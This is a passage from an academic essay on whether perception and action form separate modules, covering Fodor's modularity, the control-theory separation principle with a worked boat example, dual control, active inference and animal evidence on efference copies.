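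These layers resemble Fodor's modules in that each has a narrow job and needs little information. But they are closed to beliefs only in a trivial sense, because these robots have no central store of beliefs. The robots show that dividing a system by task can produce useful behaviour, but not that human minds work this way.

Held's research offers some evidence that animals divide seeing and moving by task. His group found that kittens reared without seeing their paws could use vision to guide their walking but not to reach accurately. When kittens had seen their paws with only one eye, they could reach accurately using that eye but not the other. Kittens therefore seem to learn guided walking and guided reaching through separate practice. This suggests that the systems responsible are at least partly independent, though it doesn't show that they are encapsulated.

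Hurley's shared circuits model also contains many units of this kind. She proposed separate circuits for different movements and goals, such as grasping food, using chopsticks and impressing one's boss, with more or less flexible connections between them. She cites an experiment in which a chimpanzee called Sheba had to point to the dish with fewer sweets to receive the dish with more. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount, but when the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals she had learned, she immediately chose the smaller number. On Hurley's interpretation, seeing more sweets was rigidly tied to pointing at them, while the numerals allowed Sheba to separate what she saw from what she did. The circuits resemble encapsulated modules less as such connections become more flexible.

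Other embodied accounts leave less room for modules. Noë denies that perception is a process in the brain, describing it as a skilful activity of the whole animal, and he thinks that a creature without thought couldn't see. He therefore can't accept a module that perceives by itself, though he allows that the brain may contain internal representations. The enactive account that Bermejo and colleagues defend goes further. It holds that a perceiver's skills and her environment depend on each other and change together, so there are no fixed units to describe first and connect afterwards. The philosopher Anthony Chemero similarly holds that perception and action should always be studied as parts of a system that includes the agent and the environment.

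These accounts may be right that the whole animal sees, but Hurley warned against inferring how the mechanisms inside an animal work from a description of what the animal does. A kitten that can guide its paw with one eye but not the other is still a single animal exploring its surroundings, yet what it learned through one eye is not available when it uses the other.

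## Can estimating the world and choosing an action be solved separately?

Control theory is the engineering of steering things such as ships and robot arms. Its separation principle gives conditions under which a designer can separately work out the best way to estimate the state of the world and the best way to act on it, then combine the two solutions without losing performance. In 2018 Baltieri and Buckley proposed that this principle gives the separate-modules claim an exact form. If they are right, whether perception and action are separate depends partly on whether living things meet those conditions.

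The principle applies to a system with two parts. An estimator, which plays the role of perception, infers the state of the world from noisy measurements. A controller, which plays the role of action, uses that estimate to choose a command. The controller also sends the estimator a copy of every command, which corresponds to the efference copy.

Baltieri and Buckley list five conditions:

1. Linear dynamics. Doubling a push doubles its effect, and measurements change in proportion to what they measure.
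2. Gaussian noise. Random disturbances and measurement errors follow a bell curve.
3. Known variances. The estimator knows how large the disturbances and errors typically are. (The variance is their average squared size.)
4. Quadratic cost. The penalties for error and effort grow with their squares.
5. Known inputs. The estimator knows everything that pushes the system, including its own commands and any outside forces.

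They call these conditions "necessary and sufficient", but not all of them are necessary. In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) prove a version of the principle for disturbances that need not be Gaussian and can include sudden jumps. The estimator must then compute the true average of the possible states given the measurements, which may be harder than the usual calculation. So an animal that fails one of the five conditions might still have separable perception and action.

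### A boat in fog

Suppose that a boat is trying to stay beside a buoy in fog. Its position is x metres from the buoy, positive to the east and negative to the west. Every minute it takes a noisy reading y of its position and then makes a move u, while gusts of wind push it about:

next x = x + u + gust

y = x + reading error

The gusts and the reading errors each have a variance of 1. The penalty for each minute is x² + u², so being away from the buoy and moving both add to it.

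The estimator first predicts the boat's position by adding the last move to its last estimate. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction K of the difference between the reading and the prediction. K is the estimator's gain. If the prediction's error has variance P, the best gain is P / (P + 1), which gives the reading more weight when the prediction is less reliable. After the correction, a variance of P / (P + 1) remains, and the next gust adds 1. Once the process has settled down, P stays the same from one minute to the next:

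P = P / (P + 1) + 1, so P² = P + 1

This gives P ≈ 1.618 and K ≈ 0.618. The costs of distance and movement do not appear anywhere in the calculation.

To find the controller's gain, pretend that the boat knows exactly where it is. Suppose that being at x, and acting as well as possible from then on, costs S × x² (leaving aside the cost of future gusts, which no move can change). The best move minimises x² + u² + S(x + u)², and some algebra gives u = −S / (S + 1) × x. Substituting this move back into the cost gives:

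S = 1 + S / (S + 1), so S² = S + 1

This is the same equation as before, so the control gain is also about 0.618. The boat should move back towards the buoy by about 62 per cent of the estimated distance between them. This time the variances do not appear in the calculation.

The two gains are equal only because the example uses equal variances and equal costs. If the reading errors had a variance of 2, the estimator's gain would fall to 0.5 and the control gain would stay at 0.618. If moving cost twice as much, the control gain would fall to 0.5 and the estimator's gain would stay at 0.618. Two engineers could therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, the first without knowing the costs and the second without knowing the variances.

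The controller treats the estimate as if it were the boat's true position, a policy that engineers call certainty equivalence. Under the five conditions, no other policy performs better on average, even though the estimate is usually wrong.

### Why feedback does not prevent separation

Each move the boat makes changes its position, which changes the next reading, which changes the next move. The separation principle holds despite this feedback loop, which is why Baltieri and Buckley deny that feedback alone rules out the classical sandwich.

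The separation holds because the estimator takes each move into account. If the boat moves three metres west, its true position and the estimator's prediction both shift by three metres, and the difference between them stays the same. Since no move can make later estimates more or less accurate, the controller can choose each move based only on where it will take the boat.

This takes more care to prove than it seems. Georgiou and Lindquist say a common mistake in the early literature was to assume without proof that the size of the estimator's error doesn't depend on the controller. When measurement and control are continuous, a complicated controller might conceivably extract more information from the measurements than a simple one, and a proof has to rule this out. The problem doesn't arise in the usual step-by-step version, such as the boat's.

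### A current that nobody knows about

If a steady current carries the boat d metres east every minute and neither the estimator nor the controller includes it in its model, the condition of known inputs does not hold.

The boat stops drifting on average only when its moves cancel the current, so u must settle at −d. The controller makes a move of that size only if the estimated distance is d / 0.618, or about 1.62d. The estimator doesn't account for the current, so it predicts that the move will leave the boat at 1.62d − d = 0.62d. The next reading must then raise the estimate by d, back to 1.62d. The estimator corrects only 0.618 of the difference between reading and prediction, so that difference must be about 1.62d. The boat's true average position is therefore 0.62d + 1.62d, or about 2.24d, from the buoy.

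So a current of one metre a minute keeps the boat more than two metres off target indefinitely, and the estimator places it closer to the target than it is. Baltieri and Buckley found a similar failure when they simulated a sliding block in 2019. One remedy is integral control, which adds up past errors and pushes harder the longer they persist.

But the failure doesn't show that estimation and control have to merge. A designer who suspects a steady current can make its strength a second unknown for the estimator to work out, and the controller can then subtract the estimated current from each move. Engineers call this state augmentation. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, Kreidl (2025) notes that it can bring many problems back into standard form. It doesn't help with a force that nobody thought to include, but that is a gap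 in the system's model of the world, and a system with no division between perception and action could have the same gap.

### When acting is also a way of finding out

A more serious difficulty arises when an action affects how much the system learns. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives examples such as walking closer to read a sign and switching on a light before searching a room. The control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that a controller facing an uncertain process must both steer and probe it, and called this dual control.

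Corva gives a numerical example that would fit the boat if the fog thickened with distance from the buoy. The variance of the reading error is 1 + x² instead of 1, where x is the boat's distance from the buoy in metres. Before the next reading, the variance of the predicted position is 2 wherever the boat goes. If the boat stays at the buoy, the best estimator gain is 2/3, and the variance after the reading is about 0.67. If it moves two metres away, the best gain is 2/7, and the remaining variance is about 1.43. The estimator's gain depends on the controller's choice, so the two engineers can no longer work independently.

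*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) presents an even simpler model. The controller doesn't know how strongly its input affects the result, and each measurement equals that unknown strength times the input, plus noise. With no input, it learns nothing about the strength. If its estimate and the noise each have a variance of 1, an input of 1 reduces the estimate's variance to 0.5, while an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. A controller may therefore benefit from a larger input than the immediate task requires.

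*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares several controllers in a problem of this kind. One of them reduces its actions when it is very uncertain about their effects. This caution can make things worse, because the controller may hardly act at all and so never learn what its actions do. In the paper's two-step task, the best first action is a push in either direction rather than zero, because even a push that might go the wrong way provides information for the second step.

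Certainty equivalence can also fail badly over time. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, study a system in which small actions produce weak measurements. When the controller estimates that little is wrong, it does little, so it receives little information that could correct the estimate. They prove that, for some intermediate strengths of this information, certainty equivalence has only a limited total advantage over a fixed plan that ignores all measurements. A controller that occasionally makes a larger move to gain information has an advantage that keeps growing as long as the task lasts.

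In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions don't affect the uncertainty of later estimates. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" half of the argument and gave a counterexample. Wang and colleagues explain that such exceptions are possible because an action may change how much the controller learns without changing the expected cost of what follows, so the controller has no reason to act differently.

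Dual control may also matter mainly during learning. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives a controller that adds random variation to its actions until it has enough data, then switches to certainty equivalence. If brains worked like this, estimating and acting would be hard to separate in a beginner but much easier in an expert. An experiment on a well-practised movement could then mislead researchers about how people learned it.

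### Do people move in order to see?

Yeo, Franklin and Wolpert (2016), in *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough*, tested whether people plan movements partly for the information they will provide. Participants moved a handle to a target without seeing their arm. A red cursor showed where their hand was only when it moved in a certain direction, and the cursor became clearer the faster the hand moved that way. The experimenters shifted the cursor slightly from the hand's real position on each trial, so people couldn't rely on feeling where their hand was.

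People had moved almost straight to the target before the cursor began to fade. With practice, they learned to take curved paths that made the cursor visible towards the end. When the target lay in the direction that hid the cursor, they went past it and came back, so the cursor appeared on the return. During roughly the last third of a second, the cursor's visibility changed in a similar way for all target directions. A model that minimised only error and effort predicted similar paths. It didn't need a separate reward for gaining information, because a clearer view of the cursor made the final position more accurate.

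These results are good evidence that people face the dual-control problem and partly solve it, but they don't show that the visual and motor systems are one system. People learned the curved paths over many trials, and central cognition may have helped choose them. The model still has an estimator and a controller, although the calculation has to adjust them to each other.

*Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* suggests that some movements that improve sensing may not need a plan to gather information. The proposal applies to animals whose sensors adapt, responding less to a constant stimulus. An animal that uses such sensors to control its behaviour has to keep moving to keep the signal useful, and feedback control itself can produce these movements.

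Another experiment, reported in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), tested the prediction that the control gain does not depend on the amount of noise. Six people steered a randomly drifting ball towards the middle of a line on a screen. They lost points for missing the middle and for the control they used. If they had minimised their average loss, they would have responded to a given ball position the same way however strongly the ball drifted. But when the penalty for control was low, five of the six corrected errors in position more strongly under stronger drift, and four did so when the penalty was high.

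The researchers conclude that most participants were averse to risk, and accepted a higher average loss to make their results less variable. This breaks the condition of quadratic cost, so the controller needs information about how noisy the world is. But the noise was in the ball's movement, not in what people saw, so the finding doesn't show that the controller had access to the workings of vision.

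Sensory uncertainty can affect movement too, at least in theory. Berret and Jean (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, simulated a forearm balanced in an unstable position by two opposing muscles. With accurate senses, the best strategy was mostly to correct each error as it arose. With senses five times noisier than the reference level, the best strategy was to tense both muscles at once, which stiffens the arm so that it needs very little correction. Longer sensory delays had a similar effect. The best way to use the muscles therefore depends on how accurate and fast the senses are, a kind of dependence that the boat's two engineers could ignore.

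### Independent design is not encapsulation

Baltieri and Buckley argue that the separation principle agrees with Fodor's notion of encapsulation. But the principle is about whether a designer can work out the estimator and the controller independently, while encapsulation is about what information each can use once it is running.

Suppose the boat's estimator could use weather forecasts, old logbooks and anything else the crew knew to predict the gusts. Its design could still be independent of the cost of fuel, so the separation principle could still hold. But the estimator would draw on background knowledge as freely as Fodor's central systems do. Separation is therefore not evidence that perception has no access to background beliefs, which is the claim Fodor actually defended.

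Two systems can also be encapsulated even if they have to be designed together. Suppose stronger engine thrust makes the boat's movement less predictable. Human muscles behave somewhat like this, since larger commands produce more variable movements. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, a 2021 paper on human movement, notes that a designer then can't find the best estimator and controller independently. But once someone has worked out the two gains together, the boat can run the estimator and controller as encapsulated systems. The estimator receives readings and copies of commands, the controller receives estimates, and neither needs access to the other's stored information. Evolution or learning could likewise tune two encapsulated systems to suit each other.

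Even when separation holds, the estimator receives every command and the controller receives every estimate. As with the efference copy, this exchange is compatible with mutual encapsulation because each part receives only the other's finished outputs. But the standard design doesn't specify where the two parts store their information. The boat's estimator and controller both depend on the same facts about how the boat moves, and an engineer could give each its own copy or have them share one. The equations and the boat's behaviour would be the same, but only separate copies would give each part a proprietary database. Observing that a person moves optimally therefore can't show whether her perception and motor system are encapsulated from each other.

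Dual control is more of a problem for a simple version of the sandwich than for encapsulation. If the best action depends on how uncertain the estimate is, the estimator can't pass on only its best guess, but it can pass on a probability for each possibility. Kreidl describes this wider form of separation, which doesn't require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise. In one of his examples, a doctor chooses between treating a patient now and ordering tests first. The doctor needs to know how likely each illness is, not just which is most likely, but can still work out those probabilities in one step and decide what to do in another. The choice of test then affects what information the first step receives next time.

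This wider separation is hard to refute, so we learn less about the mind from it. It requires perception to deliver everything that could matter to a decision, which may be far more than the shallow outputs of Fodor's modules. It also makes the choice of action much harder to compute, since the controller has to account for how each action would change the information available to it.

The separation principle also assumes that the senses are fixed. *Optimal Population Codes for Control and Estimation*, published in 2014, examines how groups of neurons should encode sensory signals. It finds that the best code for estimating the state of the world differs from the best code for controlling it, even where certainty equivalence holds. For example, a boat that mostly needs to avoid rocks might benefit from measuring its position more precisely near them. So even where the principle applies,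 the best design for perception can depend on the goals of action.

### Does the theorem matter if brains are only roughly optimal?

Living things don't meet the five conditions exactly. Muscles and limbs are not linear, and the noise in nerves need not be Gaussian. But the theorem only gives conditions under which separate design loses no performance. When those conditions aren't met, the loss might still be very small, and an animal could well accept it to keep two simpler systems.

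In the boat example, an estimator set for readings twice as noisy as the real ones would use a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.618, but its average squared error would rise only from about 0.62 to 0.67. The main model of reaching in *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* assumes that noise doesn't depend on the size of the signal, so estimation and control are independent. When noise grew with the signals instead, estimation and control interacted only slightly. The speed of the movement still mostly affected control, and the uncertainty of vision still mostly affected estimation.

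That result doesn't hold for every task. Berret and Jean's forearm model needs a different strategy when sensory feedback is poor, and Maynard-Zhang and colleagues describe cases where the loss from ignoring the value of information grows without limit. The loss from separating estimation from action choice seems to depend on the task, so there may be no single answer for the whole brain.

Baltieri and Buckley anticipate the objection that approximate separation may be good enough. They accept that the first four conditions could hold approximately. For instance, a nonlinear system can be roughly linear over a small range. They deny that the fifth can, because the copy of motor signals is "either present or not", and they warn that without the copy, estimates quickly become imprecise and control becomes unstable.

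This seems too strong. A copy can be noisy, late or incomplete, and even losing it need not be disastrous. Suppose the boat's estimator stops receiving commands and always predicts that the boat will stay where it is. If both gains remain at 0.618, the average squared error of the estimates rises from about 0.62 to 0.76, but the boat stays near the buoy and its average cost rises by only about 6 per cent. In the unknown current, the boat does better without the copy, settling 1.62d from the buoy instead of 2.24d. Its moves and the current cancel each other there, so the prediction that it will stay put is correct on average.

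The boat is an easy case because it gets a fresh reading before every move and doesn't drift away faster the further it goes. Losing the efference copy could matter much more with long delays, or with something as unstable as a person standing on one leg. But the example shows that the best possible performance requires an efference copy, and that a system can fall short of this requirement by degrees. If brains turned out to have no efference copy, they would not be using the standard optimal design, but they could still have separate systems for estimating and acting. An estimator that received no motor commands would, if anything, be more encapsulated than one that did.

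## Does active inference remove the boundary between perception and action?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory on which perceiving and moving are two ways of making the brain's predictions match its sensations. Baltieri and Buckley argue that an active inference agent has no separate modules for perception and action, partly because it works without the efference copy that the best estimator needs under the separation principle.

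### Prediction error and free energy

Active inference extends predictive processing, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) gives the example of reading, in which the meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges. Each level sends back up the prediction error, the difference between its actual and predicted activity, and the level above uses this error to correct its predictions.

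The reason for reducing these errors is the more general principle that an animal stays alive by keeping its sensations within an unsurprising range, as a fish does by staying in water. A sensation is surprising, in the technical sense used here, if it is improbable given the brain's model of how sensations arise. Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a sensation with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 6.9.

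The animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation. It can calculate free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, and reduce that instead. Under some simplifying assumptions, free energy amounts to a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision, which reflects how reliable the brain takes the signal or prediction to be.

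### Two ways to reduce an error

Suppose that a woman's hand is at 0 centimetres and she wants to move it to 10. On this theory, her intention is a prediction that the hand will be at 10. If s is where she feels her hand to be, m is her brain's estimate of its position and g is the goal, then, leaving out constants:

free energy = ½ × [P × (s − m)² + Q × (m − g)²]

P is the precision of the sensation and Q is the precision of the goal. The estimate and the action both change in whichever direction reduces the total:

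rate of change of m = P × (s − m) + Q × (g − m)

rate of change of action = P × (m − s)

The first rule pulls the estimate towards both the sensation and the goal. If P and Q are equal, the estimate settles at 5 centimetres while the hand is still at 0. The second rule then moves the hand towards the estimate. As the hand advances, so does the estimate, until the sensation, the estimate and the goal are all at 10 and no error remains.

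The hand moves only because the estimate is wrong. If Q were zero, the estimate would match the sensation and the hand would stay where it was. According to Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, active inference explains action in general this way.

Reflexes carry out the second rule. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the thigh muscle stretches, and its sensors signal that it is longer than predicted. Neurons in the spinal cord then make the muscle contract until the error is gone. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes first, and the same circuit contracts the muscle until its length matches the new prediction. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) explain in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that action amounts to reflexes because it can reduce free energy only by changing the sensory signals.

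### Predictions in place of commands

In the standard account of movement, the brain uses a copy of its muscle commands, called an efference copy, to predict what the movement will feel and look like. Friston argued in 2011 that this copy is unnecessary because the signal that descends to the spinal cord already describes how the movement should feel, so nothing has to convert it into sensory terms. The brain's model also predicts what the person will see and hear. In *Radical predictive processing*, the philosopher Andy Clark accordingly lists efference copies and distinct controllers among the things that top-down predictions replace.

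Efference copies also help with delay, since a copy of the motor command is available before any feedback. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026) point out in *Active inference and speech motor control* that feedback from the body can be fast too. Speakers respond within about 20 milliseconds when something disturbs their jaw, but take 100 to 150 milliseconds when something alters the sound of their voice.

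Some evidence suggests that the motor cortex specifies results rather than muscle commands. In experiments by Graziano, half a second of electrical stimulation at one point in a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to the same place wherever the arm started. Critics object that such stimulation overrides the brain's normal activity. Adams and colleagues compare the connections descending from the motor cortex with the connections in the visual system that they think carry predictions. The two sets are alike in most respects, such as how widely they spread, but they start from different layers of cortex. This supports the view that the descending signals are not simple commands, but it doesn't show that they are predictions, because a signal could specify a result without predicting it.

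Predicting a movement also can't be enough to cause it. *Predictive coding and motor control*, an online essay, gives the example of someone lying limp while a masseuse wiggles her toe. The person being massaged predicts the movement without commanding it. Defenders of active inference can reply that the precision of her prediction is too low to engage the reflex. They explain in the same way how people can watch someone else's movement, and predict how it feels, without copying it. But without an independent measure of precision, this explanation will fit any case.

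A further difficulty is how the brain finds the right prediction. A reflex can turn a predicted muscle length into a contraction, but many combinations of muscle lengths would bring a hand to the same cup. Hipólito and colleagues (2021) favour active inference, but they admit in *Embodied skillful performance* that replacing commands with predictions "only apparently solves" the hardest part of this problem.

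### A block on a frictionless surface

In 2019 Baltieri and Buckley ran a simulation comparing active inference with the standard design, which uses an estimator and a controller. Each design had to bring a 1-kilogram block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface, using noisy readings. They ran each one from five random starting positions and speeds. The standard design brought the block to the target every time, and its estimates were reliable. When they added a force that was missing from the design's model, the controller still slowed the block, but not at the target, and the estimates of the block's position and speed became inaccurate.

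The active-inference agent has a false model of the world, in which an imaginary spring pulls the block to the target and an imaginary damper slows it. The agent predicts the sensations that they would cause and acts to produce them. Its estimates were very inaccurate even before the extra force, but it reached the target from all five starts and held the block there when the force began.

Baltieri and Buckley show that this agent's action rule amounts to a form of integral control, and the rules for the hand work in the same way. If a weight pulls the hand back by 3 centimetres, the action increases until the hand returns to 10 centimetres, although neither rule includes a term for the weight.

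The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the active-inference agent also sensed the block's acceleration. A bigger problem is that the standard design can be robust too. Baltieri and Buckley object that its estimator, known as a Kalman-Bucy filter, can't estimate unknown inputs. But a designer can add a steady force to the list of things to estimate, as with the current that carried the boat off course. In simplified form:

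predicted acceleration = own push + estimated force

rate of change of estimated force = gain × (measured speed − predicted speed)

new push = usual push − estimated force

If the block moves faster than predicted, the estimated force rises and the controller pushes back harder. On average, the estimate stops changing only when the prediction is right, and at that point the push cancels the force. The estimated force is a running total of past prediction errors, so this is integral control again, and the design still has a separate estimator and controller.

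An animal's ability to cope with an unexpected steady force therefore doesn't show which design it uses. Integral control is also very common in nature. Baltieri and Buckley cite evidence that the bacterium *E. coli* relies on it when adapting to chemicals.

### What the two rules share

The equations contain a better argument against separation than the simulation does. The goal appears in the rule for the estimate, so an agent's estimate of where its hand is depends partly on where it wants the hand to be. An engineer couldn't design this estimator without knowing the goal. If human perception worked like this, desires would influence its content, which Fodor denied.

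In another respect, the two rules are more separate than the standard estimator and controller. The action rule uses only the sensation and the estimate, and has no access to the goal or the model of the world. The estimating rule receives no copy of the action. If modularity is judged by what information each part can use, this agent could be more modular than the design it is meant to replace.

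It is also unclear whether the estimate should be called perception. A woman reaching for a cup can tell that her hand hasn't reached it yet. Yon and colleagues, whose objection Bradshaw and colleagues discuss, argue that a single prediction can't represent both where the hand is and where it should be. Giving the goal high precision means giving the senses low precision, so the woman should stop perceiving her movement while she makes it. But people notice and correct errors while they move.

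Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer reply that a hierarchy can contain two kinds of error. A lower-level error tracks the current state, while a higher-level one measures the difference between the expected outcome and the desired one and drives the intention to act. This answers the objection, but it also restores a distinction between working out how things are and choosing what to do, even though the two processes may share a model and a method of calculation.

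One can also accept predictive processing without active inference. In *Action Prevents Error*, the philosopher Jona Vance develops an alternative compatible with optimal feedback control, the standard approach in which a controller acts on estimates.

### Are reflexes modules?

In active inference, reflexes do much of what a controller does in other theories. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes each reflex as a closed loop that receives a set point and a gain from the brain. The set point is the muscle length the reflex should bring about, and the gain determines how strongly the reflex responds to an error.

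Such a loop looks like a good example of an encapsulated system. It is fast, responds to a narrow range of signals and runs on its own circuit. A patient who knows that the doctor is about to tap her knee still kicks. The brain can change the set point and the gain, but the reflex receives these as inputs and doesn't retrieve any information while it runs. The loop resembles Mylopoulos's motor system on a much smaller scale.

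The brain considerably affects the gain of reflexes. Damage to the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord makes reflexes brisker, which suggests the pathway normally helps restrain them. Reflexes also become exaggerated in stiff person syndrome, in which the immune system attacks an enzyme needed to make an inhibitory chemical. These cases show that a reflex, like any module, depends on signals from elsewhere, but they don't show that it has access to beliefs.

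Reflexes run from sensing to moving, so they support dividing the nervous system by task rather than into one module for perception and another for action. But sensory and motor areas still differ in active inference. Errors correct predictions in sensory areas, while reflexes fulfil predictions in the motor system. Adams and colleagues suggest that this is why the motor cortex has so few cells in the layer where other areas receive errors from lower levels.

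### Copied commands in animals

Denying that the brain needs efference copies seems to conflict with extensive evidence that motor systems send signals to sensory ones. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) distinguishes two terms for these signals. A corollary discharge is any signal from the motor system that affects sensory processing, even if it only marks when a movement occurs. An efference copy, in the paper's narrower sense, cancels the particular sensations that the movement should cause.

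Some of the earliest evidence came from eye movements. Helmholtz found that the world seems to move when a person gently presses on their own eyelid (recounted in Allen and Friston, 2016, *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*). The finger moves the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so the brain gets no advance signal that the image will shift.

In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down, so that when the fly turned, the scene moved across its eyes in the opposite direction from usual. Flies normally turn to follow a moving scene, but not when their own voluntary turn causes the motion. With its head upside down, the fly kept circling once it started to move. If its brain had switched the reflex off during voluntary movement, the reversal would have made no difference. The fly seems to have expected the scene to move in a particular direction.

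Such results don't show where the expectation comes from, since an animal that moves also feels itself moving. In crayfish, for example, certain visual neurons stop responding whether the animal moves its eyes or an experimenter moves them. To rule out this feedback, researchers have to block the movement and record the motor command that would have produced it. In goldfish, cells connecting the two sides of a visual area fired in time with flicks of the eyes, and kept doing so after the experimenters paralysed the eye muscles.

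The clearest case is the cricket, which sings loudly enough to dull its own hearing. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig cut the nerves that could carry feedback from singing and found that the auditory neurons were still inhibited in time with the motor signals for song. They then traced this inhibition to a single neuron, which takes no part in producing the song. Activating it suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it removed their inhibition during singing. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* reports that this neuron has no effect on the neurons that detect air currents, which are inhibited at a different phase of the wing movement. The cricket must therefore have at least one more pathway of this kind.

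African electric fish, which sense their surroundings and communicate with electric pulses, use such signals in three ways. A fish's own pulse can be useful or a nuisance. A signal from the motor system blocks the response to that pulse in the pathway for communication and strengthens it in the pathway for sensing nearby objects. In a third pathway, which detects the weak electric fields of prey, the fish learns to predict the effect of its own pulse and cancels that effect.

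Curtis Bell discovered this learning in fish he had paralysed, which still issued the command for a pulse but could not produce one. He supplied an artificial pulse each time they issued the command. The sensory neurons responded strongly at first, but hardly at all after several minutes. When he stopped the artificial pulse, the command alone produced roughly the inverse of the original response, which gradually faded. The fish had learned a "negative image" of the expected sensation that cancelled the response to it.

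The evidence on self-produced sound in mammals is less decisive. A squirrel monkey's auditory cortex responds to recorded calls but not to calls the monkey is making. A similar effect occurs in people. But it is still unclear whether a motor signal inhibits the auditory cortex directly, or which route it would take.

### How Friston and Feldman reinterpret the signals

Friston accepts that the brain sends signals to sensory areas during movement. Adams and colleagues use "corollary discharge" for the predictions that the brain sends to the other senses when it plans a movement. On this reading, one model predicts both how an arm movement will feel and how it will look, and neither prediction is a copy of the other. Baltieri and Buckley likewise accept that information flows from motor to sensory areas, and question only its content.

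The physiologist Anatol Feldman also rejects the standard idea of an efference copy, but for a different reason. In his threshold control theory, the brain sets the length at which each muscle begins to resist being stretched, and movement then emerges from reflexes and the load on the limb. Adams and colleagues explain that this threshold also helps the brain interpret ambiguous signals about the body's position. The threshold is not a prediction, since the limb may come to rest somewhere other than the threshold position, and that difference is not an error.

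Both proposals fit human limbs better than they fit the electric fish. The fish's command passes through a relay to neurons in the spinal cord that fire the electric organ, and the fish keeps issuing it even when paralysed and getting no feedback from the organ. This command is hard to see as a prediction that a reflex fulfils. The negative image is a sensory prediction, but the fish derives it from a signal about the command, much as the standard account says. The cricket's neuron conveys when the wings should close, which requires no detailed prediction of the sound.

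The claim that nervous systems in general don't use information about their own commands is false. *A primer on corollary discharges* (2026) reports signals carrying such information in animals from nematodes to humans. Active inference could still be right about human arms, since evolution may have produced several solutions. It remains open whether the human signals begin as copies of commands or as predictions about sensations.

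### Recent attempts to tell them apart

Many experiments on people use sensory attenuation, the tendency for self-caused sensations to seem weaker. In a task devised by Shergill and colleagues, a lever presses on a person's left index finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force by pressing with the right finger or adjusting a device. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) explains the self-touch results by proposing that the brain uses a noisy prediction to scale down the sensation. The brain could derive this prediction from an efference copy, but it could also make it in another way.

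Attenuation doesn't always require a movement. *Prediction-based sensory attenuation is related to prediction-based motor attenuation* (2025) notes that the brain also responds less to a stimulus when an external cue warns of it. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* (2025) calls the usual efference-copy account too simplistic, because attenuation also depends partly on how predictable the timing is. *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (2025) offers an explanation based on a general tendency for judgements to drift towards the average. Attenuation by itself is therefore weak evidence for a copied command.

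Seidel and Bellebaum (2025), in *Conflicting Motor Plans and Sensory Attenuation*, tried to interfere with the copy of the motor command. People's eye movements triggered sounds. Sometimes people looked towards a target, and sometimes they had to suppress that movement and look the other way, which might produce two conflicting copies. An early brain response to the sounds changed during the experiment when people looked towards the target, but not when they looked away. This suggests that the type of movement matters as well as the predictability of the sound. But looking away is also harder and takes more attention, which might affect the response to sound without any conflict between copies.

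Speech allows a different test, because experimenters can alter a speaker's voice as she hears it. If her "head" sounds more like "had", she adjusts her vowel to compensate. Hantzsch and colleagues combined data from more than 90 people and found that, after a single altered word, speakers kept some of the adjustment in the next word. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that active inference explains this better than two leading models of speech, only one of which derives its sensory predictions from efference copies. The result counts against those models as they stand, but a model with an efference copy could also learn from a single error.

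Brain recordings provide more direct evidence of an efference copy. *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* (2026) examines attempts to grasp when no sensory signals arrive from the hand. The somatosensory cortex, which normally processes touch and body sensation, was active anyway. Activity shared with the motor cortex appeared there first, and the delay was about the time a signal would take to travel between the two areas. An efference copy should produce this pattern, although both areas might receive the signal indirectly through deeper parts of the brain. Naeem, Masterson and colleagues (2026), in *Ascending and descending motor pathways converge in the centrolateral nucleus*, describe one possible route in mice, where single cells in the thalamus combine movement signals from the motor cortex and the midbrain.

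The timing also fits active inference, because Adams and colleagues place the motor cortex above the somatosensory cortex in the hierarchy, so predictions should pass down from the motor cortex to the somatosensory cortex. *Temporal responses in sensorimotor cortex during hand movements* (2026) points to a difference in what the return signals should contain. In optimal feedback control, the somatosensory cortex sends the motor cortex estimates of the body's state, while in active inference it sends prediction errors. If a movement goes exactly as expected, the prediction errors should almost vanish, but the state estimates should not.

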